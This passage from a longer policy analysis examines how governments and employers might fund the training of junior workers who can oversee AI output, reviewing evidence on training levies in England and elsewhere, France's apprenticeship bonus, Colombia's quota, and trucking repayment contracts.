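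Managers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and was expected to fall again, 41.9% said AI would reduce their junior hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither steady growth nor steady decline. Struggling firms might be more eager to save money with AI, or they might find it easier to blame AI than a lack of customers. Either would make it hard to rely on what they say about the cause.

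In the Open University's 2026 survey of 1,500 British business leaders, 51% said that AI had affected their hiring, according to The News International's *AI is quietly wiping out entry-level jobs, experts warn* (2026). Nearly a fifth had stopped recruiting at entry level, and the great majority of those gave AI as the reason. A decision to stop hiring, unlike a forecast, is something leaders should be able to report accurately, but their explanation for it is less reliable. The percentage also doesn't show how many juniors those organisations used to hire or whether they will start again.

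The same article describes Catalyst, a London advertising agency where one junior now handles five client accounts that once needed a small team. AI does the research and writes the first drafts. The junior may get more responsibility than before, but the agency's founder, Tobias Green, worries that people who never do the tedious work will learn only how to instruct AI.

### Companies that plan to hire more juniors

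IBM plans to triple its graduate hiring in 2026, and has warned that companies that hire fewer juniors now risk running short of experienced managers within a few years, according to IMD's *How to build judgment when AI does the work* (2026). It has also changed junior developers' jobs so that they spend less time on routine code and more time with clients and other teams. Dropbox, the cloud storage company, is increasing its intake of interns and graduates by 25% because it sees young people's familiarity with AI as an advantage.

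If IBM follows through, it will have decided that training juniors is worth the cost even though AI can do much of their old work. Dropbox's plan is weaker evidence that a company values such training, because one that hires juniors for their existing AI skills may not intend to teach them anything else. Neither percentage shows how many people the companies will hire, since tripling a small intake adds few jobs. Such announcements are also good publicity, and companies that keep their hiring flat have no reason to make one.

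IBM's reasoning may not apply to smaller employers. Large German firms still employ 56% of their former apprentices five years after training them, compared with only 24% at firms with fewer than ten employees. A small insurer could agree with IBM that the industry will run short of experienced people and still expect most of the underwriters it trains to leave for other employers.

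## Evaluations of training levies

A training levy is a compulsory charge on employers, usually a share of payroll, that pays for training. Supporters argue that firms that hire trained people instead of training their own should share the cost with the firms that do the training.

### What a levy changes for the firm

Some governments spend levy money on public training, such as college courses. Others pay it back as grants to firms that train, or waive the levy for firms that spend enough on training themselves.

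In the worked example, a firm that spends 20 on a trainee with a 40% chance of leaving expects to get back 15, a loss of 5. Suppose the government charges every such firm 5.

| Design | Firm's result if it does not train | Firm's result if it trains | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Levy pays for public courses | −5 | −10 | 5 |
| Levy pays a grant of 5 per trainee | −5 | −5 | 0 |
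| Levy waived if the firm spends at least 5 on training | −5 | −5 | 0 |

If the levy pays for public courses, the firm is 5 poorer whether or not it trains, so it has no more reason to train than before. The courses may still produce skilled people, but only in skills that a course can teach. The grant and the waiver both close the gap, because the firm is 5 better off only if it trains.

A waiver doesn't encourage more training once a firm already trains enough to earn it. Suppose the firm also has a trainee with only a 10% chance of leaving, whom it would train without any help. Spending 20 on that trainee already earns the waiver, so the firm would still lose 5 by training the other one. With a grant of 5 per trainee, the firm trains both, but half of the grant money is deadweight, meaning public money that pays for training that would have happened anyway.

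A waiver also gives firms that have not spent enough on training an incentive to book a cheap course or start counting their usual staff meetings as training.

### Britain's industrial training boards

Britain's training levies originally funded grants to firms. The Industrial Training Act of March 1964 allowed the government to set up a training board for each industry, with members from both employers and trade unions. A board could charge the firms in its industry a levy and pay grants to those whose training met its standards. The engineering board charged 2.5% of payroll, five times the rate of today's levy. A firm that trained many people could get back more than it paid, at the expense of firms that trained few.

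Small firms complained about the paperwork and about paying for training that suited larger ones. In 1973 Parliament limited most levies to 1% of payroll and exempted firms that trained enough people for their own needs. The exemption weakened the levies' original purpose. Poaching discourages firms from providing training that would benefit a worker's next employer, and exempt firms had no reason to provide it. In the early 1980s the government abolished most of the boards, although construction still has one.

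Each board covered its whole industry, so there was no group of similar firms outside the levy to compare against. Manufacturers had fewer apprentices in the mid-1970s than when the boards began, but they also employed fewer people overall, and these totals don't show how many apprentices they would have had without the boards.

### How the 2017 levy works

The Apprenticeship Levy, which began in April 2017, charges employers 0.5% of payroll less an allowance of £15,000, so only those with a payroll above £3 million pay it. An employer with a payroll of £10 million owes

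0.5% × £10,000,000 − £15,000 = £35,000

a year. In England the money goes into an online account that the employer can use for apprenticeships. Until August 2026 the government added 10%, which made £38,500 if all the employer's staff worked in England, and each payment expired after 24 months.

In England, a firm can enrol a manager it has employed for years as an apprentice, as long as the manager follows an approved programme.

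The levy works like a grant up to the balance in the employer's account, but it pays only for approved training and assessment. The employer still has to cover the apprentice's wages and the time colleagues spend supervising. In the worked example, the account would more than close the gap of 5 if course fees made up 8 of the 20, but would leave the firm 2 short if they made up only 3.

Even an employer with an empty account paid little in fees, because the government covered 90% of them, and 95% from April 2019. The government covered the same shares for smaller employers outside the levy.

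### Whether levy payers trained more

The best evidence comes from *The impact of the Apprenticeship Levy on Apprenticeships and other training outcomes* (Patrignani, Conlon and colleagues, 2021). The study links English apprenticeship records to a business register. It compares changes at levy payers between the academic years 2015/16 and 2018/19 with changes at other firms that had done a similar amount of training and were of similar size or in the same industry. It uses the change at the other firms to estimate what would have happened to the levy payers without the levy.

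Among businesses with 50 to 249 employees, the share that took on at least one apprentice rose from 48% to 55% at levy payers and fell from 36% to 25% at non-payers. The gap grew by 18 percentage points, but 11 of those points came from the fall at non-payers.

The most careful comparison covers about 3,360 levy payers with payrolls of £3 million to £8 million and about 55,200 similar businesses not subject to the levy. The figures below are the number of apprentices who started per 1,000 employees.

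| Level of apprenticeship | Levy payers in 2015/16 | Estimated effect by 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate (level 2, like the exams English pupils take at 16) | 12 | +2 |
| Advanced (level 3, like those they take at 18) | 9 | +2 |
| Higher (level 4 and above, up to a master's degree) | 1 | +1 |

The effects are relative to the comparison group. At the two lower levels, levy payers started fewer apprentices than before, but the decline was slower than in the comparison group.

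Even if the levy caused the whole difference, most of the training it paid for would have happened without it. These levy payers started about 22 apprentices per 1,000 employees before the levy. Assuming they still started about 20 per 1,000 in 2018/19, the extra five would be roughly a quarter of that total, and the other three-quarters would be deadweight.

The levy may also have caused only part of the difference. Firms that did not pay it depended on a separate pot of public money that seems to have run short, so some of them may have wanted apprentices but been unable to get funding. That would widen the gap between them and the levy payers. It would also help explain why the effect appears even just above the threshold, where firms have little levy money to spend. An employer with a payroll of £4 million pays in only £5,000 a year, which usually covers only part of the cost of one apprenticeship.

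The results for businesses with fewer than 50 employees are less reliable. Among those that had not trained anyone before, annual apprenticeship starts per 1,000 employees rose by 19 to 41 more at levy payers than at other firms. But Patrignani and colleagues identified some levy payers by the fact that levy money had paid for at least one of their apprentices, so firms that trained apprentices were more likely to be counted as levy payers. This problem should affect the comparison near the threshold less, because that comparison selects employers by their payroll.

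Patrignani and colleagues call their evidence "strongly suggestive" of a positive effect on the number of apprenticeships. It is good evidence that large employers did better than small ones, but weaker evidence that the country gained apprenticeships, because the same pattern would appear if the levy moved training from small firms to large ones. Nationally, apprenticeship starts fell from about 500,000 a year before the levy to about 390,000 in 2018/19.

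### Who the apprentices are

The mix of apprenticeship levels changed more than the total number of starts. Intermediate apprenticeships fell from as much as 60% of starts to 37%, or from roughly 300,000 a year to 144,000. Higher apprenticeships rose from 4% to 19%, or from roughly 20,000 a year to 74,000. Other reforms at the time encouraged the same shift, but it was larger at levy payers. Among large firms that already trained a lot, higher-level starts per 1,000 employees grew by 5 more at levy payers than at other firms.

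A shift from small firms to large ones also changes who gets trained. According to Edge, a British education charity, smaller businesses mostly offer level 2 and 3 apprenticeships and are much more likely than large ones to take school-leavers.

*Staying the course* (Huband-Thompson and Lillywhite, 2026), a report for the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, finds that apprenticeship starts by people aged 16 to 24 have fallen by 35% since the levy began, and that people aged 25 or over made up 51.3% of starts in 2024/25. But the levy does not explain the whole decline among young people. *Levying Up* (2025), by the Fabian Society, a left-leaning think tank, puts the fall since 2017 at 31% for all starts and 34% for young people, so starts by older people must have fallen too. FE News reports that starts by under-19s fell from 130,000 in 2014/15 to 75,000 in 2024/25, a period that begins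 before the levy was introduced.

These age figures have no comparison group, and they count how many apprentices started rather than how much training they received. New rules in the same period required apprenticeships to last at least 12 months and apprentices to spend at least a fifth of their time on off-the-job training, so a smaller number of apprentices may each have learned more. But only 65.4% of apprentices now complete their programmes.

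Targets for apprenticeship starts can also favour cheap training. Gatsby's *The impact of policy changes on apprenticeship starts* (2026) found that past surges in starts came mostly from shorter apprenticeships that needed fewer resources. A government that wanted to train overseers would therefore learn little from the number of starts.

### Relabelled training and unspent money

An employer has to pay the levy whether or not it trains anyone, and loses any money it doesn't use in time. Often the cheapest way to use the money is on training the employer had already planned. A bank that used to buy courses for its managers can instead use the levy to enrol them as apprentices.

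There are signs that many employers relabelled training they would have paid for anyway. In September 2026 the government withdrew funding from 16 programmes, including those for team leaders, operations managers and chartered managers. According to the official factsheet *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026), employers used some apprenticeship programmes mainly for the professional development of established staff aged 25 and over. Figures in *The Milburn review's proposals on apprenticeships miss the bigger economic picture* (Crawford-Lee, 2026) suggest that about 70% of apprentices on the chartered manager degree programme were at least 25. But age alone does not prove relabelling, because a firm may give an older employee training that it would not otherwise have paid for.

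Patrignani and colleagues found no fall in other kinds of publicly funded training at levy payers. This seems to contradict the idea that firms relabelled training they already did, but the study can't measure the most likely kind of relabelling, because its records exclude courses that firms bought privately or ran themselves. If a bank replaced a management course of this kind, the data would not show that the old course had disappeared.

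At first, many employers used none of their levy money. In 2018/19, employers paid in almost £2.4 billion and spent £716 million from their accounts, or about 30% of what they paid in. The difference overstates how much they eventually lost, because they had two years to spend each payment.

The government can use money that large employers leave in their accounts to fund apprentices at smaller firms. FE Week, a newspaper for colleges and training providers, reports that England has spent its full apprenticeship budget in recent years. However, the budget is smaller than the amount the levy raises. For 2025–26, FE Week gives estimates of £4.4 billion in levy receipts and £3.075 billion in English apprenticeship funding. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland receive part of the difference, and the Treasury keeps the rest, which Crawford-Lee puts at about £1 billion for 2027–28. For employers,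 the part the Treasury keeps is a payroll tax that does not change the price of training.

### The Growth and Skills Levy

The government has since turned the Apprenticeship Levy into the Growth and Skills Levy, which keeps the charge but changes how employers can use the money. Since August 2026 the government no longer adds 10% to employers' payments, and new payments expire after 12 months instead of 24. The employer with a payroll of £10 million could previously build up as much as £77,000 over two years, but can now build up only £35,000. The shorter deadline should reduce unspent balances, but it also gives employers less time to plan new training and so a stronger reason to relabel training they already provide.

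Training for new apprentices under 25 is now free to the employer. For older apprentices, an employer that has emptied its account now pays 25% of the fees, up from 5%. Camden (2026), in *Employers face paying more for training older apprentices*, reports that the government plans to make employers pay that 25% even when they have money in their accounts, with the change phased in from September 2027. The table shows what £10,000 of training for someone aged 25 or over would cost the employer in cash.

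| Rules | Employer has levy money left | Employer's account is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2026 | £0 | £500 |
| Since August 2026 | £0 | £2,500 |
| Reported plan | £2,500 | £2,500 |

The plan is part of the response to a review of youth unemployment by Alan Milburn, a former cabinet minister. According to Crawford-Lee, the review suggests ministers should be ready to halve funding for older apprentices by 2031–32. It would also end the Treasury's share of the levy. As of November 2026, the government had yet to say whether it would accept all the recommendations, according to Camden's *Milburn sets out apprenticeship shake-up to favour young people* (2026).

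Ministers hope that employers will take on young people instead. Crawford-Lee objects that charging more to train a healthcare assistant as a nurse does not create a vacancy for a 17-year-old. She leads a council of universities that would lose funding, but her objection is reasonable, because an employer that needs a nurse cannot hire a school-leaver instead. A price change should work better where a firm can fill the same job with a beginner or an existing employee.

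Making training free also does little if employers don't want the trainees. The government created foundation apprenticeships for people just starting work. It pays for all of the training and gives the employer up to £2,000. *Let levy funds pay foundation apprentice wages and create VCSEs* (Camden, 2026) reports that only 160 people started one in the first nine months. New programmes often begin slowly, but the Fabian Society proposes to raise take-up by letting employers spend levy money on half of apprentices' wages, which suggests that fees were not the main cost holding employers back.

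Much of the new training is short. Employers can now use the levy for courses of 30 to 140 hours, some of which teach managers how to choose, introduce and govern AI systems. The government has also cut the minimum length of an apprenticeship to 8 months, to help people with relevant experience, according to a minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026). A 140-hour course that teaches managers to have an AI system's decisions checked would not teach an underwriter to recognise a bad decision.

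The levy came closest to paying for overseers at level 7, which is equivalent to a master's degree and includes programmes for solicitors and accountants. In January 2026 the government stopped funding this level for new apprentices aged 22 or over, and most graduates are at least 22 when they start professional training. Employers hurried to enrol people before the change. Chowen, in *Apprenticeships for under 19s still sinking*, reports that over-25s made up half of all starts between August and January as a result. Level 7 starts reached 28,800 between August 2025 and April 2026, up 11.6% on the year before, according to OneFile's *Apprenticeships on the rise*. Employers clearly respond to the price of this training, at least in deciding when to enrol people. It will take a few years to see whether they now train fewer professionals or pay for the same training themselves.

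One argument for the cut was that level 7 apprentices were less likely than other students at that level to live in the most deprived areas (12% against 17%, according to Skills England's *Evidence on defunding of level 7 apprenticeships*). Another was that law and accounting firms had trained graduates long before the levy existed, so much of the money was probably deadweight. But those firms could bill clients for their trainees' routine work. In the worked example, the surplus from that work is enough for the firm to train without a grant of 5, but once AI does the work, the firm trains only with the grant. Deadweight measured before AI could do much junior work may therefore be a poor guide to what a levy would achieve now.

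### Other countries' levies

Australia's Training Guarantee, which began in 1990, required employers with a payroll above A$200,000 to spend at least 1% of it on training, and later 1.5%, or pay the shortfall to the tax office. In official surveys, employers' spending on formal training was 2.2% of wages in 1989, 2.9% in 1993 and 2.5% in 1996. The government suspended the scheme in 1994 and then abolished it, so the rise and fall in spending are consistent with the scheme having had a modest effect.

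The average employer was already spending more than the law required before it took effect. The law gave such a firm no reason to train more people, as in the worked example. The scheme could have changed decisions only at firms below the minimum, which also had the most to gain from relabelling other spending as training. Employers also had to document their training to comply, so some of the recorded increase may reflect better record-keeping. The only employers outside the scheme were very small, so there is no good comparison group.

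Singapore has had a training levy since 1979. Employers pay 0.25% of the first S$4,500 of each employee's monthly wage, or at most S$135 a year per employee. The levy goes into a fund that subsidises approved courses and some of the wages employers pay while staff attend them. An employer pays almost the same levy whether or not it trains, but gets the subsidy only if it does, so the subsidies serve the same purpose as the grant in the example.

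Through a programme called SkillsFuture, the government also gives money for courses directly to citizens, from its own budget rather than from the levy. Everyone aged 25 or over received S$500 of credit from 2016, and those aged 40 or over received a further S$4,000 in 2024. In the worked example, giving the trainee a credit of 5 could close the gap as well as a grant to the firm, but only if the trainee could use it to pay the employer for on-the-job training, whereas SkillsFuture credit pays for courses.

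Singapore's levy applies to all employers, so it has no obvious comparison group. Studies that compare people who took subsidised courses with people who did not can show whether the courses raised pay, but not whether the levy led employers to train more people. Course subsidies are also open to fraud. In 2017 a criminal syndicate used a network of companies to claim nearly S$40 million for training that never took place.

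Denmark's fund pays for teaching and reimburses the wages that firms pay apprentices while they are at vocational school. Employers contribute a fixed amount for each full-time employee. Since 2018, firms with too few apprentices for the number of vocationally trained people they employ have also paid an extra charge, so a firm below its target saves money with each apprentice it adds. Because the extra charge rises with the number of skilled people a firm employs, it comes closer than the English levy to making firms pay for relying on training provided by others. The fund covers the whole country, so a national before-and-after comparison would mix its effect with those of other changes. Comparing firms just above and just below their targets would be more informative.

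In the German city-state of Bremen, employers pay 0.27% of payroll into a fund that gives firms €2,250 a year for each apprentice. A firm with a €10 million payroll pays €27,000, which it gets back if it has 12 apprentices. Employer groups challenged the law, but the state's constitutional court upheld it in December 2024.

The grant covers about 28% of the average German firm's yearly net cost per apprentice, which is enough to change the decision of firms that were already close to training. But the fund pays for every apprentice, including those firms would have trained anyway. If a group of firms had 100 apprentices and the grant raised this to 105, the fund would spend €236,250 a year, or €47,250 for each extra apprentice. Most of this would be a transfer between employers rather than a cost to society. Bremen may eventually provide better evidence than the national levies, because researchers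 can compare its firms with those just across the border in Lower Saxony, which has no such fund. That comparison can't show much yet, since a three-year apprenticeship that began in 2025 will not finish until 2028.

### Whether a levy could pay for overseers

A levy like England's, which pays only course fees, would probably do little to increase the training of overseers, because the largest costs are the junior's salary and the senior's time. Even for German apprentices, who attend vocational school, pay and trainers' time make up most of the firm's costs. An insurer training a junior underwriter would still bear most of the cost, and might choose courses over supervised cases because the courses are free.

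A levy could pay for supervision instead, for example through a grant for each hour a senior underwriter spends reviewing a junior's unaided decisions. It would be hard to prove that the hour was training, because senior underwriters already review files as part of their job. An insurer could relabel that work more easily than a bank can relabel a management course. An inspector would need to see the junior's original decision, the correction and some evidence that the junior had made the decision without AI.

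Paying for results would avoid some of this. An outside body could plant errors in AI work and pay the employer when a trainee learns to find them without help. Paying for high scores would encourage employers to hire people who were already good, while paying for improvement would encourage them to make sure the first score was low. Testing people before they are hired, or paying by the average improvement in a profession, would reduce these problems but make the scheme more complicated. The tests would also need to change often enough that employers could not just teach the answers.

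The levy would not have to be large if it funded trainees whom firms would not otherwise train. In the earlier example, an insurer would lose $10,000 by training an underwriter, although the training would bring a combined gain of $40,000. A $10,000 grant would cover the insurer's loss. If three-quarters of the grants went to people whom insurers would have trained anyway, the fund would spend $40,000 for each extra underwriter. Of this, $30,000 would go to insurers that did not need it, but this would return money that insurers had paid in. The levy could still be worthwhile if it was cheap to run and collecting it did little harm.

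If policyholders rather than rival insurers receive most of the benefit of training, a levy is a clumsy remedy. In the earlier example of this kind, the insurer would need a $40,000 grant to train an underwriter, and it would still have little reason to give the new underwriter enough time to check anything. Liability for errors would give the insurer a reason both to train the underwriter and to allow time for checks.

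A charge on payroll also fits badly with the problem of AI replacing juniors. An English employer that cuts ten juniors earning £35,000 each reduces its levy bill by £1,750 a year. This gives it a tiny incentive to make the cuts, and it contributes less to training just as it stops providing any. Denmark's extra charge suggests a better base. If insurers paid according to how many experienced underwriters they employed, with a deduction for each junior they trained, an insurer that dismissed its juniors and recruited from rivals would pay more. An insurer that employed no underwriters would still pay nothing, so the levy would have to be small enough not to discourage firms from employing experienced underwriters.

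## Evaluations of subsidies, hiring quotas and repayment contracts

A government can subsidize training from general taxation instead of a levy on employers, require firms to take trainees, or let firms charge trainees who leave early. In the worked example, a firm expects to lose 5 by training someone. A subsidy of 5 would cover that loss, and a hiring quota would make the firm train if the penalty for refusing were more than 5. A repayment contract gives the firm some of its money back if the trainee leaves early, and may persuade the trainee to stay.

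### France's hiring bonus

In July 2020 France began paying employers up to €8,000 in the first year of an adult apprentice's contract, and €5,000 for an apprentice under 18. French apprentices split their time between an employer and a training centre, and can study for anything from a basic trade certificate to a master's degree. An earlier first-year subsidy of €4,125 had gone only to firms with fewer than 250 employees, and only for apprentices studying at or below the level of the baccalauréat, the exam at the end of secondary school. The new bonus dropped both limits, although larger firms had to commit to a target for hiring apprentices and similar trainees. *Apprentissage un bilan des années folles*, published by the French economic research institute OFCE, calculates that the bonus and existing tax exemptions together covered the whole first-year cost of employing most apprentices.

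The number of people starting apprenticeships rose from 321,000 in 2018 to 852,000 in 2023, according to a spending review by two government inspectorates, IGAS and IGF (2024). But a reform in 2018 had also made it much easier to open training centres, so the bonus does not account for all of the growth.

Chouc, Filippucci and colleagues (2024), in *Évaluation du plan « 1 jeune 1 solution »*, used the rule for larger firms to separate the two. Firms with more than 250 employees received an average of €2,830 per apprentice, compared with €5,960 at smaller firms, because some large firms were far from the hiring target and did not claim the bonus. Firms just above the threshold hired 18% fewer apprentices than firms just below it, and most of the gap came from firms that had not met the target. Extending this result to all employers, Chouc and colleagues attribute 80,500 of the 479,000 apprentices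 hired in 2020 to the bonus, or 56% of the increase since 2019. They advise caution because the estimate assumes that all firms respond like those with 50 to 1,000 employees. OFCE separately estimates that the bonus led to 252,000 of the 458,000 apprentice jobs created after its introduction, a similar share.

If the bonus led to 80,500 of the 479,000 hires, employers would have made the other 83% anyway, and the government paid for about six apprentices for each additional one. Nearly 80% of apprentices work at firms with fewer than 250 employees, according to a government answer to the Assemblée nationale, so the average payment was about €5,300. A rough estimate of the cost per additional apprentice is therefore €32,000. This overstates the spending the new bonus added, because part of the money replaced the earlier subsidy and the bonus did not cover hires made before July.

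The effect of a small increase in the subsidy is a better guide. France Stratégie (2024), a government policy institute, reports that an extra €1,000 of aid raises apprentice employment by 7.2%. Suppose firms employ 100 apprentices and receive €5,000 for each. Raising the payment to €6,000 would increase the number of apprentices to about 107 and the total cost from €500,000 to €643,000, or about €20,000 per additional apprentice. If there were no existing subsidy, the first €1,000 would cost about €15,000 per additional apprentice.

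Neither estimate includes the cost of the training centre or the tax exemptions. OFCE puts total spending, including both, at €26,000 per apprentice in 2023. The state would have spent some of that anyway, because many apprentices would otherwise have been full-time students.

### More graduates, then less money

Higher education accounted for 62% of the growth in apprenticeships between 2018 and 2023, according to IGAS and IGF. OFCE's *Et pour quelques milliards de plus* reports that the share of apprentices in higher education rose from 38.3% in 2018 to 62.5% in 2022. Employers had received nothing for these apprentices under the earlier subsidy, so the bonus lowered the cost of hiring them more than it did for other apprentices.

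This was poor targeting for a policy against youth unemployment, since graduates usually find work without help. It might suit a government that wants more overseers, because future lawyers and analysts are more likely to come through higher education. But the evaluations measure the number of contracts, not whether apprentices learned to judge work in their field. The contracts are also short, averaging 13.4 months.

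Firms might have recruited some of the graduates anyway. Chouc and colleagues found no sign that firms hired apprentices in place of temporary staff or interns, but a bank could still have used the bonus to hire a business student it would otherwise have given a permanent job a year later.

Public spending on apprenticeships rose from €6.8 billion in 2018 to €24.1 billion in 2024, according to OFCE (2026). The government has repeatedly cut the bonus it pays employers. The table shows the maximum bonus for an adult apprentice in higher education. The 2026 amounts come from ADF Formation's *Guide employeurs alternance 2025* (2026).

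| Start of rules | Firm with fewer than 250 employees | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| 2023 | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| February 2025 | €5,000 | €2,000 |
| March 2026, two-year qualification | €4,500 | €1,500 |
| March 2026, bachelor's or master's degree | €2,000 | €750 |

OFCE points out that a large firm hiring an apprentice at the highest levels now receives €750 from the state and must pay €750 towards the apprentice's course.

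New French apprenticeship contracts fell by 4.9% in 2025, to 847,000, with a drop of 7.7% in higher education and 0.7% in secondary education. DEPP (2026), the education ministry's statistics office, recorded the first drop in the total number of apprentices in ten years. If a €1,000 change in the bonus changed hiring by 7.2% in either direction, the 2025 cuts should have reduced hiring by about 10%. The actual fall was smaller, even though the job market was also weakening. Firms that tried apprentices because they were nearly free may have decided they were worth paying for. The estimate from 2020 may also have overstated the effect of the bonus.

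France could afford to make apprentices nearly free for employers because their wages are so low, averaging €1,082 a month before deductions in 2025. A junior underwriter on a hypothetical salary of €40,000 a year would cost about three times as much, and a bonus of €8,000 would cover only a fifth of that salary. The bonus could still be enough for firms that were already close to deciding to train, but many others would need far more.

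### Colombia's apprentice quota

A 2003 reform in Colombia required firms with at least 15 workers to take on a minimum number of apprentices, which rose in steps with firm size. For example, a firm with 29 workers needed one apprentice, and a firm with 30 needed two. The reform also set a maximum number, lowered the minimum wage for apprentices, and let firms pay a fee for each required apprentice they did not take on.

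*Unwilling to Train?* (Caicedo, Espinosa and Seibold, 2022) examines how Colombian firms responded to the reform. The number of apprentices rose from about 0.3 to about 5 per 100 full-time workers, according to *How Colombian firms responded to new apprenticeship regulations*, a summary by the Barcelona School of Economics. The quota and the lower apprentice wage began together, so this increase doesn't measure the effect of the quota alone. The steps in the quota give better evidence of its effect. Before the reform, the number of firms changed smoothly with firm size, but afterwards firms clustered around the sizes at which the quota rose.

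Firms in sectors that need highly skilled workers, and firms in sectors that do not, clustered on opposite sides of each step.

| Response | Sectors with high skill needs | Sectors with low skill needs |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the firm | Stayed just below a step to avoid a higher minimum | Grew to reach a step and raise their maximum |
| Apprentices taken | Fewer than the minimum on average | Close to the maximum on average |
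| Fee | About 60% of firms paid it | Almost no firms paid it |

The fee equaled the full minimum wage, while an apprentice earned only 50% to 75% of it. For firms that chose to pay the fee, the staff time and other non-wage costs of taking on an apprentice must therefore have exceeded the value of the apprentice's work by at least 25% to 50% of the minimum wage. In low-skill sectors, apprentices could do useful work almost at once for less than the normal minimum wage, so firms wanted as many as the law allowed.

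Caicedo and colleagues used these choices to estimate what training costs firms and simulated the effects of the reform. Apprentices gained in every sector, and most low-skill firms made higher profits. Workers who were already trained lost the most, especially in low-skill sectors, where they faced competition from cheaper apprentices. The estimated effect on overall welfare was positive. Setting a different apprentice minimum wage for each sector could have brought similar benefits while giving firms less reason to change their size.

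The results suggest that a simple quota might not produce more overseers. Insurance, law and software resemble the sectors where most firms preferred to pay the fee rather than train apprentices. A general quota might therefore increase apprenticeships in shops and warehouses while insurers paid the fee. A higher fee would force more insurers to train, but in the worked example that would be worthwhile only where training costs less than the 40 it adds to later output. An insurer could also meet the quota by having its apprentices click through a model's decisions all day, which might teach them little about overseeing it.

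Colombian retailers wanted apprentices because they were cheap labour. If AI does the routine work for even less, more firms that once welcomed apprentices may prefer to pay the fee instead, as high-skill firms did.

### Repayment contracts for truck drivers

A training repayment contract needs no public money. In *Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training*, Hoffman and Burks (2017) studied one at a large American trucking company that taught beginners to drive heavy trucks. The course took two to three weeks and led to a commercial licence that any trucking firm would accept. Private schools charged several thousand dollars for similar training.

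Until 2002 the company offered the course free, with no obligation to stay. It then began charging new drivers $3,500 to $4,000 if they left within 12 months. Some years later it replaced this with an 18-month contract, under which the debt started at about $5,000 and fell by about $65 a week. The company had to get each contract certified in the states where it had training schools, and some states took longer than others. Hoffman and Burks could therefore compare drivers who started at about the same time with and without a contract.

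Both contracts reduced the rate at which drivers quit by about 15%. Under the 12-month contract, the effect was largest in the second half of the year, and many drivers left soon after week 52. The contracts showed little sign of attracting a different kind of recruit. New drivers under a contract were no more productive than those without one.

A penalty for leaving may change which drivers leave, because a company with thousands of drivers cannot easily negotiate with each of them and doesn't know how much each one wants to go. Without these obstacles, a driver who gained more by leaving than the company lost could agree with the company on a smaller payment and leave. The penalty would then affect only who pays whom, not who leaves.

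The 18-month contract reduced quitting most in months 13 to 18, when drivers owed least. This is odd because drivers who wanted to leave had reason to wait until the debt had shrunk, so the effect should have been strongest in the first months. Hoffman and Burks suggest that drivers may have wanted to finish what they had signed up for, or may not have understood that the debt was falling.

The company collected only about 30% of what leavers owed, even though it used collection agencies and reported unpaid debts to credit agencies. This limits how much such a contract could help the firm in the worked example. Suppose the contract cuts the trainee's chance of leaving from 40% to 34% and sets the penalty at 20, the full cost of training. The firm then has a 66% chance of a return of 25, worth 16.5, and a 34% chance of being owed 20, of which it collects 30%, worth about 2. The total of 18.5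 is less than the cost of 20, so the firm does not train. If it could collect every debt, it would expect 23.3 and would train.

### Who gained from the contracts

Hoffman and Burks also built a model of drivers' decisions to stay or quit, and used it to estimate what the contracts were worth to each side. The last column adds the two estimates.

| Contract | Company's profit per driver | Driver's welfare | Total |
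|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,123 | $57,933 | $61,056 |
| 12 months | $4,907 | $54,840 | $59,747 |
| 18 months | $5,210 | $54,231 | $59,441 |

In these figures, drivers lose more than the company gains. Hoffman and Burks put little weight on the total because it depends on assumptions about things like how well drivers predict their own productivity. They are more confident that the company gained and the drivers lost.

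But the comparison assumes that the company trains the same people either way. If a ban on contracts led it to stop training, people who could not afford a private school might be unable to become drivers. Drivers in a group studied more closely had an average credit score of 586, compared with an American median of 723, so many of them would have struggled to borrow the school fee.

The contracts kept drivers longer and made their training more profitable, but the study did not measure whether the company trained more people as a result. The company was already training thousands of drivers a year without a contract, at an estimated profit of $3,123 each.

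Poaching was also only part of the company's problem. Among the quarter of leavers who answered a survey, 48% had left trucking or were unemployed, 40% were driving locally or regionally, and 12% had moved to another long-haul job. Many people disliked spending weeks away from home. A contract that keeps someone in a job they dislike protects the firm's investment but does not prevent a useful skill from being wasted elsewhere.

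### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining a rival for a set time after leaving. It protects an employer's investment in training more directly than a repayment contract, because a rival cannot hire the worker during that time simply by paying off the worker's debt.

Evan Starr tested how enforcing noncompete clauses affects training in *Consider This* (2019). Starr compared occupations in which employers often go to court over these clauses with occupations in which they do so much less often, across American states whose courts differ in how willing they are to enforce them. Moving from no enforcement to an average level was associated with 14% more training, mostly paid for by the firm, and with hourly wages about 4% lower.

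Firms therefore seem to train more when workers cannot easily take their skills to a rival. This supports the theory that losing trained staff discourages training. But extra training would normally raise pay, so the lower wages suggest that workers lost bargaining power and employers kept the return on the training. A wage cut also affects everyone in the occupation, including people who received no extra training. Starr's evidence is less direct than the trucking study's, because states with strict enforcement may differ in other ways that affect those particular occupations.

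Hoffman and Burks cite a study that found turnover among Michigan inventors outside the car industry fell by 8% after the state began to enforce the clauses, about half the effect of the trucking contracts.

A non-compete clause can be more damaging for an overseer than a repayment debt. An experienced underwriter of chemical plants may have only a few possible employers, all of them rivals. If one insurer has little such work and another has too much, the clause keeps the underwriter at the insurer where they are less useful. A fee for leaving still allows the move when it is worth enough, as in Moen and Rosén's model, but a non-compete clause allows it only if the old employer agrees.

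### Whether such contracts trap workers

Critics of repayment contracts argue that a worker who would owe $4,000 for quitting and has no savings may put up with unsafe work, unpaid hours or a bully. The employer then has less reason to fix the conditions that often make people want to leave. The Hechinger Report's *For would-be truck drivers, the road can be rough* describes class actions over pay and conditions at American trucking firms, and reports that nine in ten drivers at large carriers leave within a year. One former trainee compared a company's training programme to a "money mill".

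How a repayment contract affects workers depends on its terms. The company in Hoffman and Burks's study charged drivers it fired as well as those who quit. Managers said this was meant to stop drivers from getting themselves fired to escape the debt, and that they did not fire drivers to collect it, but a less scrupulous firm could. Under the 12-month contract, a driver who left in week 51, after giving the company nearly a year of work, owed as much as one who left in week 3.

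A worker can also owe money for training that was worth little. When training consists mostly of time with an experienced colleague, an employer can put almost any price on it, and nobody outside the firm can check whether that price is fair. If a bank values its "mentoring programme" at $30,000, there is no market price to compare that with, as there is for a driving licence. Trainees who accept low pay in return for a promise of teaching also risk getting little of value, but they can leave without a debt.

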